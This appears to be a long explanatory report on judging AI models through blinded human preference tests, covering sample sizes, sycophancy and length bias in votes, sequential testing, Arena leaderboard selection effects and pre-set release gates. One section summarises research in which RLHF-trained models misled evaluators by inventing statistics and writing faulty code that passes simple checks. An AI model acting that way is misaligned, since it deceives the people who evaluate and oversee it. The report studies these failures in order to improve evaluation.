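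Prolific used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities that make several answers rise and fall together, and found that a single factor explained 65 percent of the variation across the participants' five ratings. Most people apparently formed one general impression and let it influence their other ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. If the publisher's editor prefers the candidate on tone, relevance and completeness, the team shouldn't count that as three independent pieces of evidence.

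The match between 65 and 66 percent is probably a coincidence, though Prolific thinks it is "probably not a coincidence". The two figures are on different scales, because five unrelated ratings would give a first factor of about 20 percent, while random guessing would get 50 percent of predictions right. How closely people's ratings agree with each other also doesn't directly affect how well a program can predict them from the text.

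Some participants did weigh one quality against another. In about 17 percent of decisive votes, they chose one model overall but rated the other higher on at least one quality. These participants rated their likelihood of using the winner again at 4.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.52 for those whose ratings nearly all favored the same model. A win rate counts reluctant and enthusiastic choices equally, so the editor's written reasons are worth keeping next to the count.

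### Do substance, length and flattery win votes?

A common worry about preference is that people choose answers for their length or sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. To test this, Prolific counted a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and a "cheap win" when a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1.

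That ratio probably makes the voters look a little better than they are. If two answers are equally long and equally flattering, a vote for the more effective one counts as a taste win, but a vote for the other doesn't count as a cheap win, so people voting at random could produce a ratio above 1. Prolific also found that the gap between the two kinds of win shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. It attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface qualities decide more votes.

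Odds ratios, which medical researchers use to compare treatments, are more informative here. The candidate's 30 wins and 18 losses give it odds of 30/18, or 1.67. In Prolific's analysis, an odds ratio is the factor by which an answer's odds of winning change when it leads by one standard deviation in a feature, roughly a typical difference between two competing answers. Two evenly matched answers have odds of 1. If one is more flattering by one standard deviation and the odds ratio is 1.33, its odds rise to 1.33 and its chance of winning is

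1.33 / (1 + 1.33) ≈ 0.57

The table converts each odds ratio into the chance of winning an otherwise even match.

| One answer leads in | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Chance of winning | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

Longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones. Substance helped most, but flattery also helped, and its advantage didn't shrink when Prolific controlled for substance. People also slightly preferred unwarranted confidence, with an odds ratio of 0.91 for choosing the answer that expressed uncertainty more accurately.

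The within-model figures adjust for how often each model wins overall. For sycophancy, the pooled figure is 1.33 and the within-model figure is 1.12, which suggests that the more flattering models tended to win more often. Prolific attributes most of the difference to weak models that happen to flatter, and treats 1.12 as the true reward for sycophancy. But weak models usually lose, so if they flattered the most, the pooled figure would be lower than the within-model one. The more flattering models may have won for other reasons, but if flattery helped them win, 1.12 is too low.

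Flattery alone is unlikely to explain the candidate's win rate of 62.5 percent, because the candidate would need to be more flattering by about 4.5 standard deviations at an odds ratio of 1.12, or 1.8 at 1.33. Shortening a book description also offers few chances to flatter. A team testing a model that gives authors feedback on their manuscripts should worry more. Developers who train models on large numbers of votes should also worry more, because training can amplify a small but steady reward for flattery. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

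Prolific sells human evaluation, so it benefits commercially from a finding that ordinary people have good taste. The participants also came from its own platform. AI judges scored the features, so "substance" here means what an AI judge considered effective. If a confident wrong answer fooled both the AI judge and the participant, the result would count as a preference for substance. Random scoring errors would usually pull the odds ratios towards 1, so the real effects could be larger than those in the table.

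### Preferred answers that are wrong

People often prefer the more accurate answer, but not reliably. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a small test in which people compared pairs of answers with the relevant source material in front of them. They called a tie in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72 percent), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored higher for correctness. The AI judge may have been wrong in some of the remaining 16, but human preference would still be a weak substitute for a fact check.

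The gap can widen when developers train a model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a small model more accurate or only more convincing. The model chose between two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

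The evaluators were wrong 42.9 percent of the time before the training and 58.5 percent afterwards, which is worse than chance, although the model had hardly become more accurate. Their error rate also rose in the two other set-ups, from 40.8 to 48.2 percent with a reward model based on Arena votes, and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming problems. The trained models made up statistics to support wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. Wen and colleagues didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training, but this blinding didn't prevent the rise in errors.

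A later re-examination casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. Since the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

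Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the set-up based on Arena votes, using the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retest the set-up behind the rise from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, though that set-up's reward model also lacked the story. They accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it.

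The experiment is therefore better evidence about evaluators than about training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. People with so little time have to rely on the argument in front of them, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) similarly found that arguments written by models changed how plausible people found an answer. The publisher's editor should have the book at hand and no tight time limit, and a colleague should check the facts separately.

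### More thinking, fewer votes

Many models can reason before they answer, and developers let users choose how much. More reasoning usually raises benchmark scores, but it may not win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 compared three reasoning-effort settings in its chat application. After an adjustment for style, GPT-5 ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Without the adjustment, low and medium tied for 18th and high ranked 20th. GPT-5 Chat, a version that doesn't reason first, tied for first after the adjustment.

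Scale AI suspected that GPT-5 might be losing because users voted in the middle of their own conversations, so it asked a separate group to write prompts specifically to compare the models. GPT-5 still lost most of its decisive comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents.

Prolific found something similar in HUMAINE. AI judges gave reasoning models top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but those models finished in the bottom half on human preference. Prolific describes their answers as careful and clinical, and thinks people prefer answers that feel more alive.

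The voters may have missed the benefit of the extra reasoning, or there may have been little benefit. Most everyday questions don't need much thought, and a user can reasonably prefer a livelier answer to a question about dinner. Scale AI also notes that OpenAI optimised this version of GPT-5 for programming and for work as an agent, although the model did no better on the programming prompts in its chat application. Votes on chat are good evidence for choosing a chat setting, but a team that used them to choose a setting for checking contracts could easily pick the wrong one.

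### Does a preferred tool save time?

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The times they recorded themselves showed that tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

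The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so its results don't show what current models can do. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now needed about 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones needed about 4 percent less. Both estimates are compatible with AI making no difference. METR believes they understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

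The second experiment has made the slowdown finding out of date, but it doesn't show that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

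None of these people compared two unnamed models, so their expectations probably contributed to their impressions. Blinding would remove that influence, though the editor could still prefer a draft that is pleasant to read but takes longer to correct.

A team can compare two models without relying on anyone's impression. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, chosen at random, and had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The publisher could similarly assign a model at random to draft each description and record how long the editor takes to get it ready for print.

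Measurements of time saved should cover the whole job. If a draft saves the editor ten minutes but adds fifteen to the fact-checker's work, the publisher is slower overall. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that output didn't rise to match. Reviewing the code took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often.

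### Why 60 clean outputs aren't enough

Suppose the editor reads all 60 of the candidate's outputs and finds no serious fault, such as an invented quotation. The candidate's true failure rate could still be nearly 5 percent. If each output has the same chance p of failing, and failures are independent, the probability of 60 clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. A failure rate is hard to rule out if it would produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time. The highest such rate satisfies

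(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n, the number of clean outputs, is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Outputs checked, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A fault that affects 1 percent of outputs has a 55 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 60. If the publisher uses the model for 5,000 texts a year, it can expect about 50 with that fault.

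The rule also assumes that the editor notices every failure. If the editor catches only half of them, 60 apparently clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. The limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so 60 requests about novels provide no evidence about how often the model misstates a dosage in a medical handbook.

The win rate is even worse at detecting rare failures, because each comparison counts once no matter how bad the losing text is. If the candidate libels an author in one output out of a hundred and loses all of those comparisons, its win rate falls by about one percentage point at most, even though the libel could expose the publisher to a lawsuit.

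### Long tasks and long use

The editor's test compares finished texts of a few hundred words. Many people now use models as agents, which carry out a long series of steps, such as searching files, writing a program and running it. Small differences between models can grow over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. A judge who compared one step from each would find both correct 97 percent of the time and would have little reason to prefer either. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, which can narrow the gap, but comparing single steps also wouldn't show which model is better at repairing them.

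Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that HUMAINE's conversations are too short to show whether a model gets worse over a long one. Longer comparisons are time-consuming. If each task took a person eight hours, as in METR's pilot, completing 60 tasks with each of two models would take 960 person-hours.

The clear winner of a comparison on long tasks may still not be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

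Some effects on users also appear only after weeks. A HUMAINE participant votes after about 15 minutes, before acting on any advice. Someone who wants to leave a job and asks whether they should may like the answer that supports leaving, and find out months later whether it was good advice. A flattering answer is most likely to do harm after the vote.

Repetition is a milder problem of the same kind. An opening line that pleases the editor once becomes tiresome on every page of a catalogue, and an editor who compares only two descriptions at a time can easily miss this. The colleague could also lay out 20 descriptions from each model as two unnamed catalogues and ask the editor which one the publisher should print. To learn how a model affects the staff who use it, the publisher could assign each person one of the models at random for a month, hide its name in the software, and count the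 corrections and complaints.

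## How many comparisons does a verdict need?

Even on short texts, where a blinded preference works best, a lead of 30 to 18 could be luck. If the editor liked both models equally, each decisive comparison would be like a coin toss, and 48 tosses rarely give exactly 24 heads. The publisher needs to know how uneven a split chance alone could produce, and how many comparisons it would take to rule chance out.

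### Could 30 to 18 be luck?

Let p be the candidate's true win rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the candidate wins exactly k of n decisive comparisons is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k comparisons out of n. With p at one half and n at 48, the chances of 30 wins, 31 wins and so on up to 48 add up to 5.6 percent. The incumbent could just as easily have had the lucky run, so the team doubles this to 11 percent. That is the two-sided p-value, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30–18 between two equally good models. It isn't the chance that the models are equally good.

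By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A 31–17 split has a p-value of 0.06 and a 32–16 split has one of 0.03, so the candidate's result would have been significant if two verdicts had gone the other way.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of win rates that the result doesn't rule out at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval for the candidate's true win rate runs from about 47 to 76 percent, so the editor might slightly prefer the incumbent or might choose the candidate three times out of four.

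If the team counts each tie as half a win, the interval around the candidate's 36 out of 60 runs from roughly 49 to 71 percent. The interval is narrower partly because ties pull every score towards one half. The evidence for a difference doesn't change, because swapping the models' names on a tied pair doesn't affect the count, and an exact test still gives a p-value of 0.11. Treating 36 out of 60 as the result of 60 coin tosses would wrongly give a p-value of about 0.16, because it ignores that a half-win varies less than a win or a loss.

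### Planning the number in advance

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive comparisons a test needs. It starts from the smallest preference margin the team wants to detect, δ. When two models are close, the standard error of the win rate over n decisive comparisons is about 1/(2√n). To be significant at the 5 percent level, the observed win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the true win rate were exactly that far away, the observed rate would pass the line only half the time. To pass it 90 percent of the time, the true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors out, so

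δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The table is based on a tie rate of one in five, as in the editor's test, and three minutes per comparison.

| True win rate | Margin (δ) | Decisive comparisons | Prompts, with 20% ties | Editor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,570 | 8,210 | 410 hours |
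| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,310 | 66 hours |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 328 | 16 hours |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 82 | 4 hours |

With 48 decisive comparisons, the editor's test could reliably detect only a true win rate of about 73 percent or more. If the candidate's true win rate is 62.5 percent, repeating the same test would give a significant result about one time in three. Detecting that rate reliably would take 168 decisive comparisons, or about 210 prompts.

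An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that two models are equal. If the candidate's true win rate were 55 percent, a test of this size would miss the difference more than nine times out of ten. Lee argues that many inconclusive human evaluations had too few judgments. To show that a candidate is not appreciably worse, a team needs a non-inferiority test, which starts from a stated limit on how much worse the candidate may be.

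Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 48 decisive comparisons, the candidate needs at least 32 wins, or 67 percent, for a significant lead. If its true win rate is 55 percent, any such lead is more than three times its true margin.

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Most pairs were easy to separate. The median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 comparisons to detect. But six pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points takes about 500. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, 27 of 66 pairs were also within 10 points, so seeing the programs run evidently doesn't make the choice easy.

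Ties were also more common between close models. The median tie rate was 21 percent for the close pairs on Arena, against 11 percent overall. Lee calculates that counting ties as half-wins raises the number of judgments needed by about 60 percent in one case, but appears to give a half-win the same variance as a full win. With the correct variance, a team needs the same number of decisive comparisons however it scores ties, and only has to collect enough extra prompts to replace the tied ones.

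Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the margin. In one of his worked examples, the better model wins 56 percent of 50 comparisons, and the formula gives a requirement of 731 comparisons. But a pilot of 50 has a standard error of 7 points. The true win rate could easily be 65 percent, which takes about 117 comparisons to detect, or 50 percent, which would mean there is no difference to detect. A safer method is to start from the smallest improvement that would justify switching. If the publisher wouldn't change models for a win rate below 60 percent, it should plan for 263 decisive comparisons regardless of the pilot result.

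All these figures concern one editor's preference and leave out differences between judges.

### How likely is it that the candidate is better?

The publisher's director will probably ask how likely it is that the editor really prefers the candidate. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, which a p-value does not, but it needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible win rate was before the test.

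The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every true win rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After 30 wins and 18 losses, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 31 and 19. This distribution gives about a 96 percent chance that the candidate's true win rate is above 50 percent, meaning that the editor prefers it overall, and about an 85 percent chance that the rate is above 55 percent.

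A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the result. If the models are exactly equal, the chance of 30 wins in 48 is 2.6 percent. If every true win rate is equally plausible, every number of wins from 0 to 48 is equally likely, so the chance of 30 is 1 in 49, or 2.0 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a Bayes factor of about 0.8, so the result is very slightly better evidence for exact equality than for a difference.

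Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The 96 percent figure assumes that the models differ and measures only the direction of the difference. The Bayes factor tests whether they differ at all. The hypothesis that they differ does poorly here because its uniform prior puts much of the weight on win rates such as 10 or 95 percent, which the editor's verdicts make very unlikely.

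A team that starts with equal odds on both hypotheses can combine the answers to get a 56 percent chance that the models are exactly equal, a 42 percent chance that the candidate is better and a 2 percent chance that the incumbent is better. The candidate is still about 22 times as likely as the incumbent to be the better model.

Both figures depend on the prior. If the hypothesis of a difference covers only win rates between 30 and 70 percent, the Bayes factor rises to 1.7. No prior can raise it above 4.6, its value when all the prior weight is on the observed win rate of 62.5 percent. If we expect most new models to be close to the old one, with true win rates mostly between 35 and 65 percent, the 96 percent falls to about 90 percent.

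Two different models are almost never exactly equal, so a team that has to choose one usually cares more about which is better than about whether they differ. Exact equality is plausible when the candidate might be the incumbent under a new name, or when the developer has changed only things that don't affect this kind of work.

### What does a two-point lead on Arena mean?

A leaderboard with hundreds of models can't rely on direct counts, because most pairs of models rarely meet. The Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's ratings gives each model a single strength and predicts every pairing from the difference between two strengths, using a logistic curve where Thurstone's law uses the normal one. On a rating scale like Arena's, the expected win rate of model A over model B is

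P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, each has odds of 1.5, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69 percent. The model can make this prediction even if A and C have never met.

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1,507 points, give or take 5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1,505, give or take 4. A two-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3 percent. The table shows the number of direct comparisons needed to detect leads of various sizes, with the same 5 percent error rate and 90 percent power. The March figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

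| Lead in points | Where it occurred | Expected win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top two models, early September 2026 | 50.3% | 317,000 |
| 7 | Top two models, November 22, 2026 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| 22 | Anthropic's best model over OpenAI's, March 2026 | 53.2% | 2,600 |
| 89 | The editor's 30–18 result, converted to points | 62.5% | 168 |

The two September leaders had about 99,000 votes between them, mostly from contests with other models. Those votes help place both models on the scale, but they were far too few to tell the two apart. Arena shows this uncertainty by publishing a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. It sets a model's worst possible rank by placing it below every rival whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. By that rule, Claude Fable 5 could have ranked anywhere from first to at least sixth.

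A reader would never notice a 50.3 percent win rate in everyday use. The editor's result looks far larger, but its confidence interval, converted to the same scale, runs from about 20 points behind to 200 ahead.

Giving each model a single strength is also a simplification. If one model writes better code and another writes better letters, their ratings depend on how many of the votes come from programmers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that ratings and rankings can also depend on how a platform chooses which models to pair, even with unlimited votes and no change in anyone's preferences.

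### What happens if the team looks early?

A team that checks the count every day and stops as soon as the candidate has a significant lead will too often mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose the models are equal and the team tests at the 5 percent level after each fifth of a long series of comparisons. The chance that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14 percent. It would be 23 percent if the tests were independent, but it is lower here because each test includes the verdicts from the earlier ones.

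Armitage and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in 1969. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of runs.

The publisher could make this mistake without meaning to. After an inconclusive 30–18 result, somebody will suggest adding another 60 prompts and testing the total. If the team would have stopped had the first test been significant, testing twice raises its false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 8.

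A team can plan for early looks instead. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend group-sequential tests, which have long been used in clinical trials. The team fixes the number of looks beforehand and sets a stricter threshold for each. Arviv and colleagues use the Pocock test, which has the same threshold at every look. With five equally spaced looks, the p-value must be below about 0.016 for the team to stop and declare a winner, which keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent. If the test runs to the end, it needs about a fifth more comparisons than a test with one look, but it can stop much sooner when one model is clearly better.

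Other sequential tests let the team check the results after every verdict. They track an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on the candidate in each comparison that isn't a tie. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare the candidate better as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with an error rate of at most 5 percent however often the team checks.

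ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses this rule to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The gambler stakes half the money each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. After 30 wins and 18 losses, one unit has become

1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁸ ≈ 0.73

and the gambler has lost money on a candidate that won 62.5 percent of the time. The order of the verdicts matters too, since eight wins at the start would have taken the money past 20 and ended the test.

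Betting half the money on each verdict is too much for most model comparisons. That stake makes money in the long run only if the candidate's true win rate is above 63 percent, so the rule protects well against false improvements but would usually miss a real win rate of 60 percent. The best stake is twice the amount by which the true win rate exceeds 50 percent. For a win rate of 62.5 percent, that is a quarter of the money, and the editor's verdicts would then have turned one unit into 4.6, well short of 20. The same calculation set the ceiling on the Bayes factor.

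*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible version that suits the publisher better. The test runs two gamblers, one for each model, and adjusts their stakes based on the verdicts so far. It stops when either gambler reaches the threshold. If the models might be exactly equal, the threshold should be 40 instead of 20, because either gambler could get lucky. With well-chosen stakes and a true win rate of 62.5 percent, the test would need roughly 120 decisive comparisons on average, compared with 168 for a test of fixed size, though an unlucky run could take much longer.

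Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also use a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference, and send the judge more of those. They weight each verdict to correct for this, so the result still applies to the original mix of prompts. They ranked sets of models with about 7 to 22 percent of the full number of evaluations, although part of that reduction comes from stopping early and skipping unnecessary pairings. Lee proves that redistributing judgments hardly helps in the worst case, when the differences between models are spread evenly over all kinds of prompts. The two results are compatible, because choosing prompts helps if the models differ much more on some prompts than on others and someone can predict which.

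A test that allows stopping at any time needs stronger evidence to reach a verdict. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) re-examines trial data in which 7 percent of patients died in one group and 1 percent in the other, with 100 patients in each. An earlier Bayesian analysis had put the probability of a real difference in that direction at 98 percent. A betting test turned a stake of one unit into 15.3, equivalent to a p-value of 0.065, which was not enough to stop. If the editor can finish all the planned comparisons in a few days, it is simpler to use a test of fixed size and not check the results early.

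### What if the team tried ten candidates?

Suppose the publisher tests ten candidates against the incumbent, each on its own set of 60 prompts, and reports only the best result. If all ten are exactly as good as the incumbent and there are no ties, the best will have a win rate of about 60 percent on average. Each observed rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest of ten typically lies about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent. If each candidate instead has 48 decisive comparisons, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one will do as well as 30–18.

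The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh prompts and count only the new verdicts. If the first result was luck, the new win rate will tend to fall back towards 50 percent.

Repeated selection does more damage when nobody retests. ZayxShawn let small Qwen2.5 models revise their own instructions over many rounds, keeping any change that raised the score on the same 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100 percent brought no improvement on a separate set of questions. The betting rule adopted almost no changes. The models were very small and each condition had five runs, but the mistake is statistical and larger models don't avoid it.

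The best-known dispute over selection concerns Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena published scores only for the versions that developers released, so a developer could test many variants and release only the one that scored highest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

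Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to demonstrate the effect, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A developer who published only the higher score would gain 17 points from luck alone in the first case and 38 points from some mixture of luck and quality in the second.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But that supports the criticism as much as the defence, because a developer who publishes only the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

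The disagreement is about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that finding the variant people really like best is part of a benchmark's job, so only the gain from luck is a bias.

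LMArena's figure is plausible. In the September ranking, models with about 3,000 votes had intervals of 10 or 11 points either way, so their standard error was a little over 5 points. The best of 50 identical models would typically score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 12 points. With 27 variants the error would be about 11 points, and it would double if each variant had a quarter as many votes. If Arena pools all the votes, later ones dilute the error, and an initial bias of 11 points shrinks to about 1 by the time the model has 30,000 votes.

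Eleven points is much less than 100, but it is more than the 7 points that separated the top two models in November 2026. Luck could therefore put a model in first place at its launch, when the ranking gets the most attention. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This reduces the effect of luck but leaves the other scores unpublished. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised Arena's first public reply for not addressing the unpublished scores. He argued that hiding the losing scores rewards developers for gaming the ranking and withholds useful evidence of how well they are doing. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, and suggested a limit of three at a time.

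They also described an advantage that fresh votes don't remove. Developers whose models appear more often on Arena see more of its users' prompts and can train on them. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's win rate in human votes would rise as much. The publisher would run a similar risk if it kept adjusting the candidate's instructions until the editor liked its answers to the 60 prompts, and then counted the verdicts on those same prompts.

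## How are numerical gates set in advance?

The publisher separately measures how often the candidate misstates a plot, stops mid-sentence or runs up a large bill, with gates that it writes down before the test. Even a clear preference across hundreds of comparisons wouldn't show how often these problems occur.

### What a complete gate contains

A gate has to be specific enough that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the candidate met it. "The candidate should be accurate" is too vague. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends breaking goals like this into checks. For a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents, "accurate" might mean that dates and numbers match the documents, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents don't contain enough information.

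A complete gate specifies the quantity, the test set, the number of items, the threshold, which side of it counts as passing, how the team will treat uncertainty, what happens if the candidate fails, and the date. The publisher might write these three a week before generating any outputs:

| | Factual errors | Broken or harmful outputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of summaries in which a fact-checker finds an error | Share of outputs that are blank, cut off or abusive, or that reveal private data | Average price of an output |
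| Test set | List A: summary requests from the log | List B: requests of all kinds from the log | List A |
| Items | 600 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Threshold and direction | No more than 2% | No more than 0.1% | No more than 3 cents |
| Uncertainty | The 95% upper bound must meet the threshold, which allows 6 errors | Same rule, which allows none | The observed average must meet the threshold |
| If the candidate fails | Keep the incumbent | Keep the incumbent | The director decides |
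| Date | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |

The first gate is much stricter than it looks because the publisher applies the 2 percent threshold to the upper bound on the error rate. If the threshold applied to the observed share, a candidate with 12 errors in 600 summaries would pass, although its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2 percent. With the upper bound, a candidate can make at most six errors. For cost, the publisher uses the observed average because a small overrun does little harm.

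Fact-checking 600 summaries at five minutes each takes 50 hours. Checking 150 would take 12.5 hours, but a single error would then fail the candidate. A candidate with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass 97 percent of the time with 600 summaries, but only 47 percent of the time with 150.

The team has to name the exact test set because scores depend on what is in it. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers changed the mix of subjects in a set of test questions, and models' ranks shifted significantly in more than half of the comparisons.

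Different failures can call for different responses. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system in which the team decides beforehand whether a failure on a given check blocks the release, sends it to a person for review or is only noted in the report. Some failures, such as exposing personal data, always block it. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), engineers examine a narrow miss by hand, while a score far below the target, such as less than 70 percent of it, leads to immediate rejection. The release rule in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) counts any check that wasn't run as failed, so a team gains nothing by skipping a test it expects the candidate to fail.

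### Why does the date matter?

Suppose the candidate makes nine factual errors in 600 summaries and fails. A colleague notices that four are misspelt names, which the copy-editor always catches, and suggests not counting them. The candidate would then pass with five errors. The suggestion is sensible and might have made a good rule if it had been set in advance. But if the four errors had been wrong dates, someone could have made an equally sensible case for not counting dates.

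In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how honest researchers can mislead themselves in this way while running only one test. They discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy said they set out to test a single hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But a pattern in pink alone, or in only one of the two groups of women, would also have fitted the theory. A p-value depends on results that could have occurred by chance but didn't, so if the researchers would have changed the analysis to suit other data, the reported p-value is too low.

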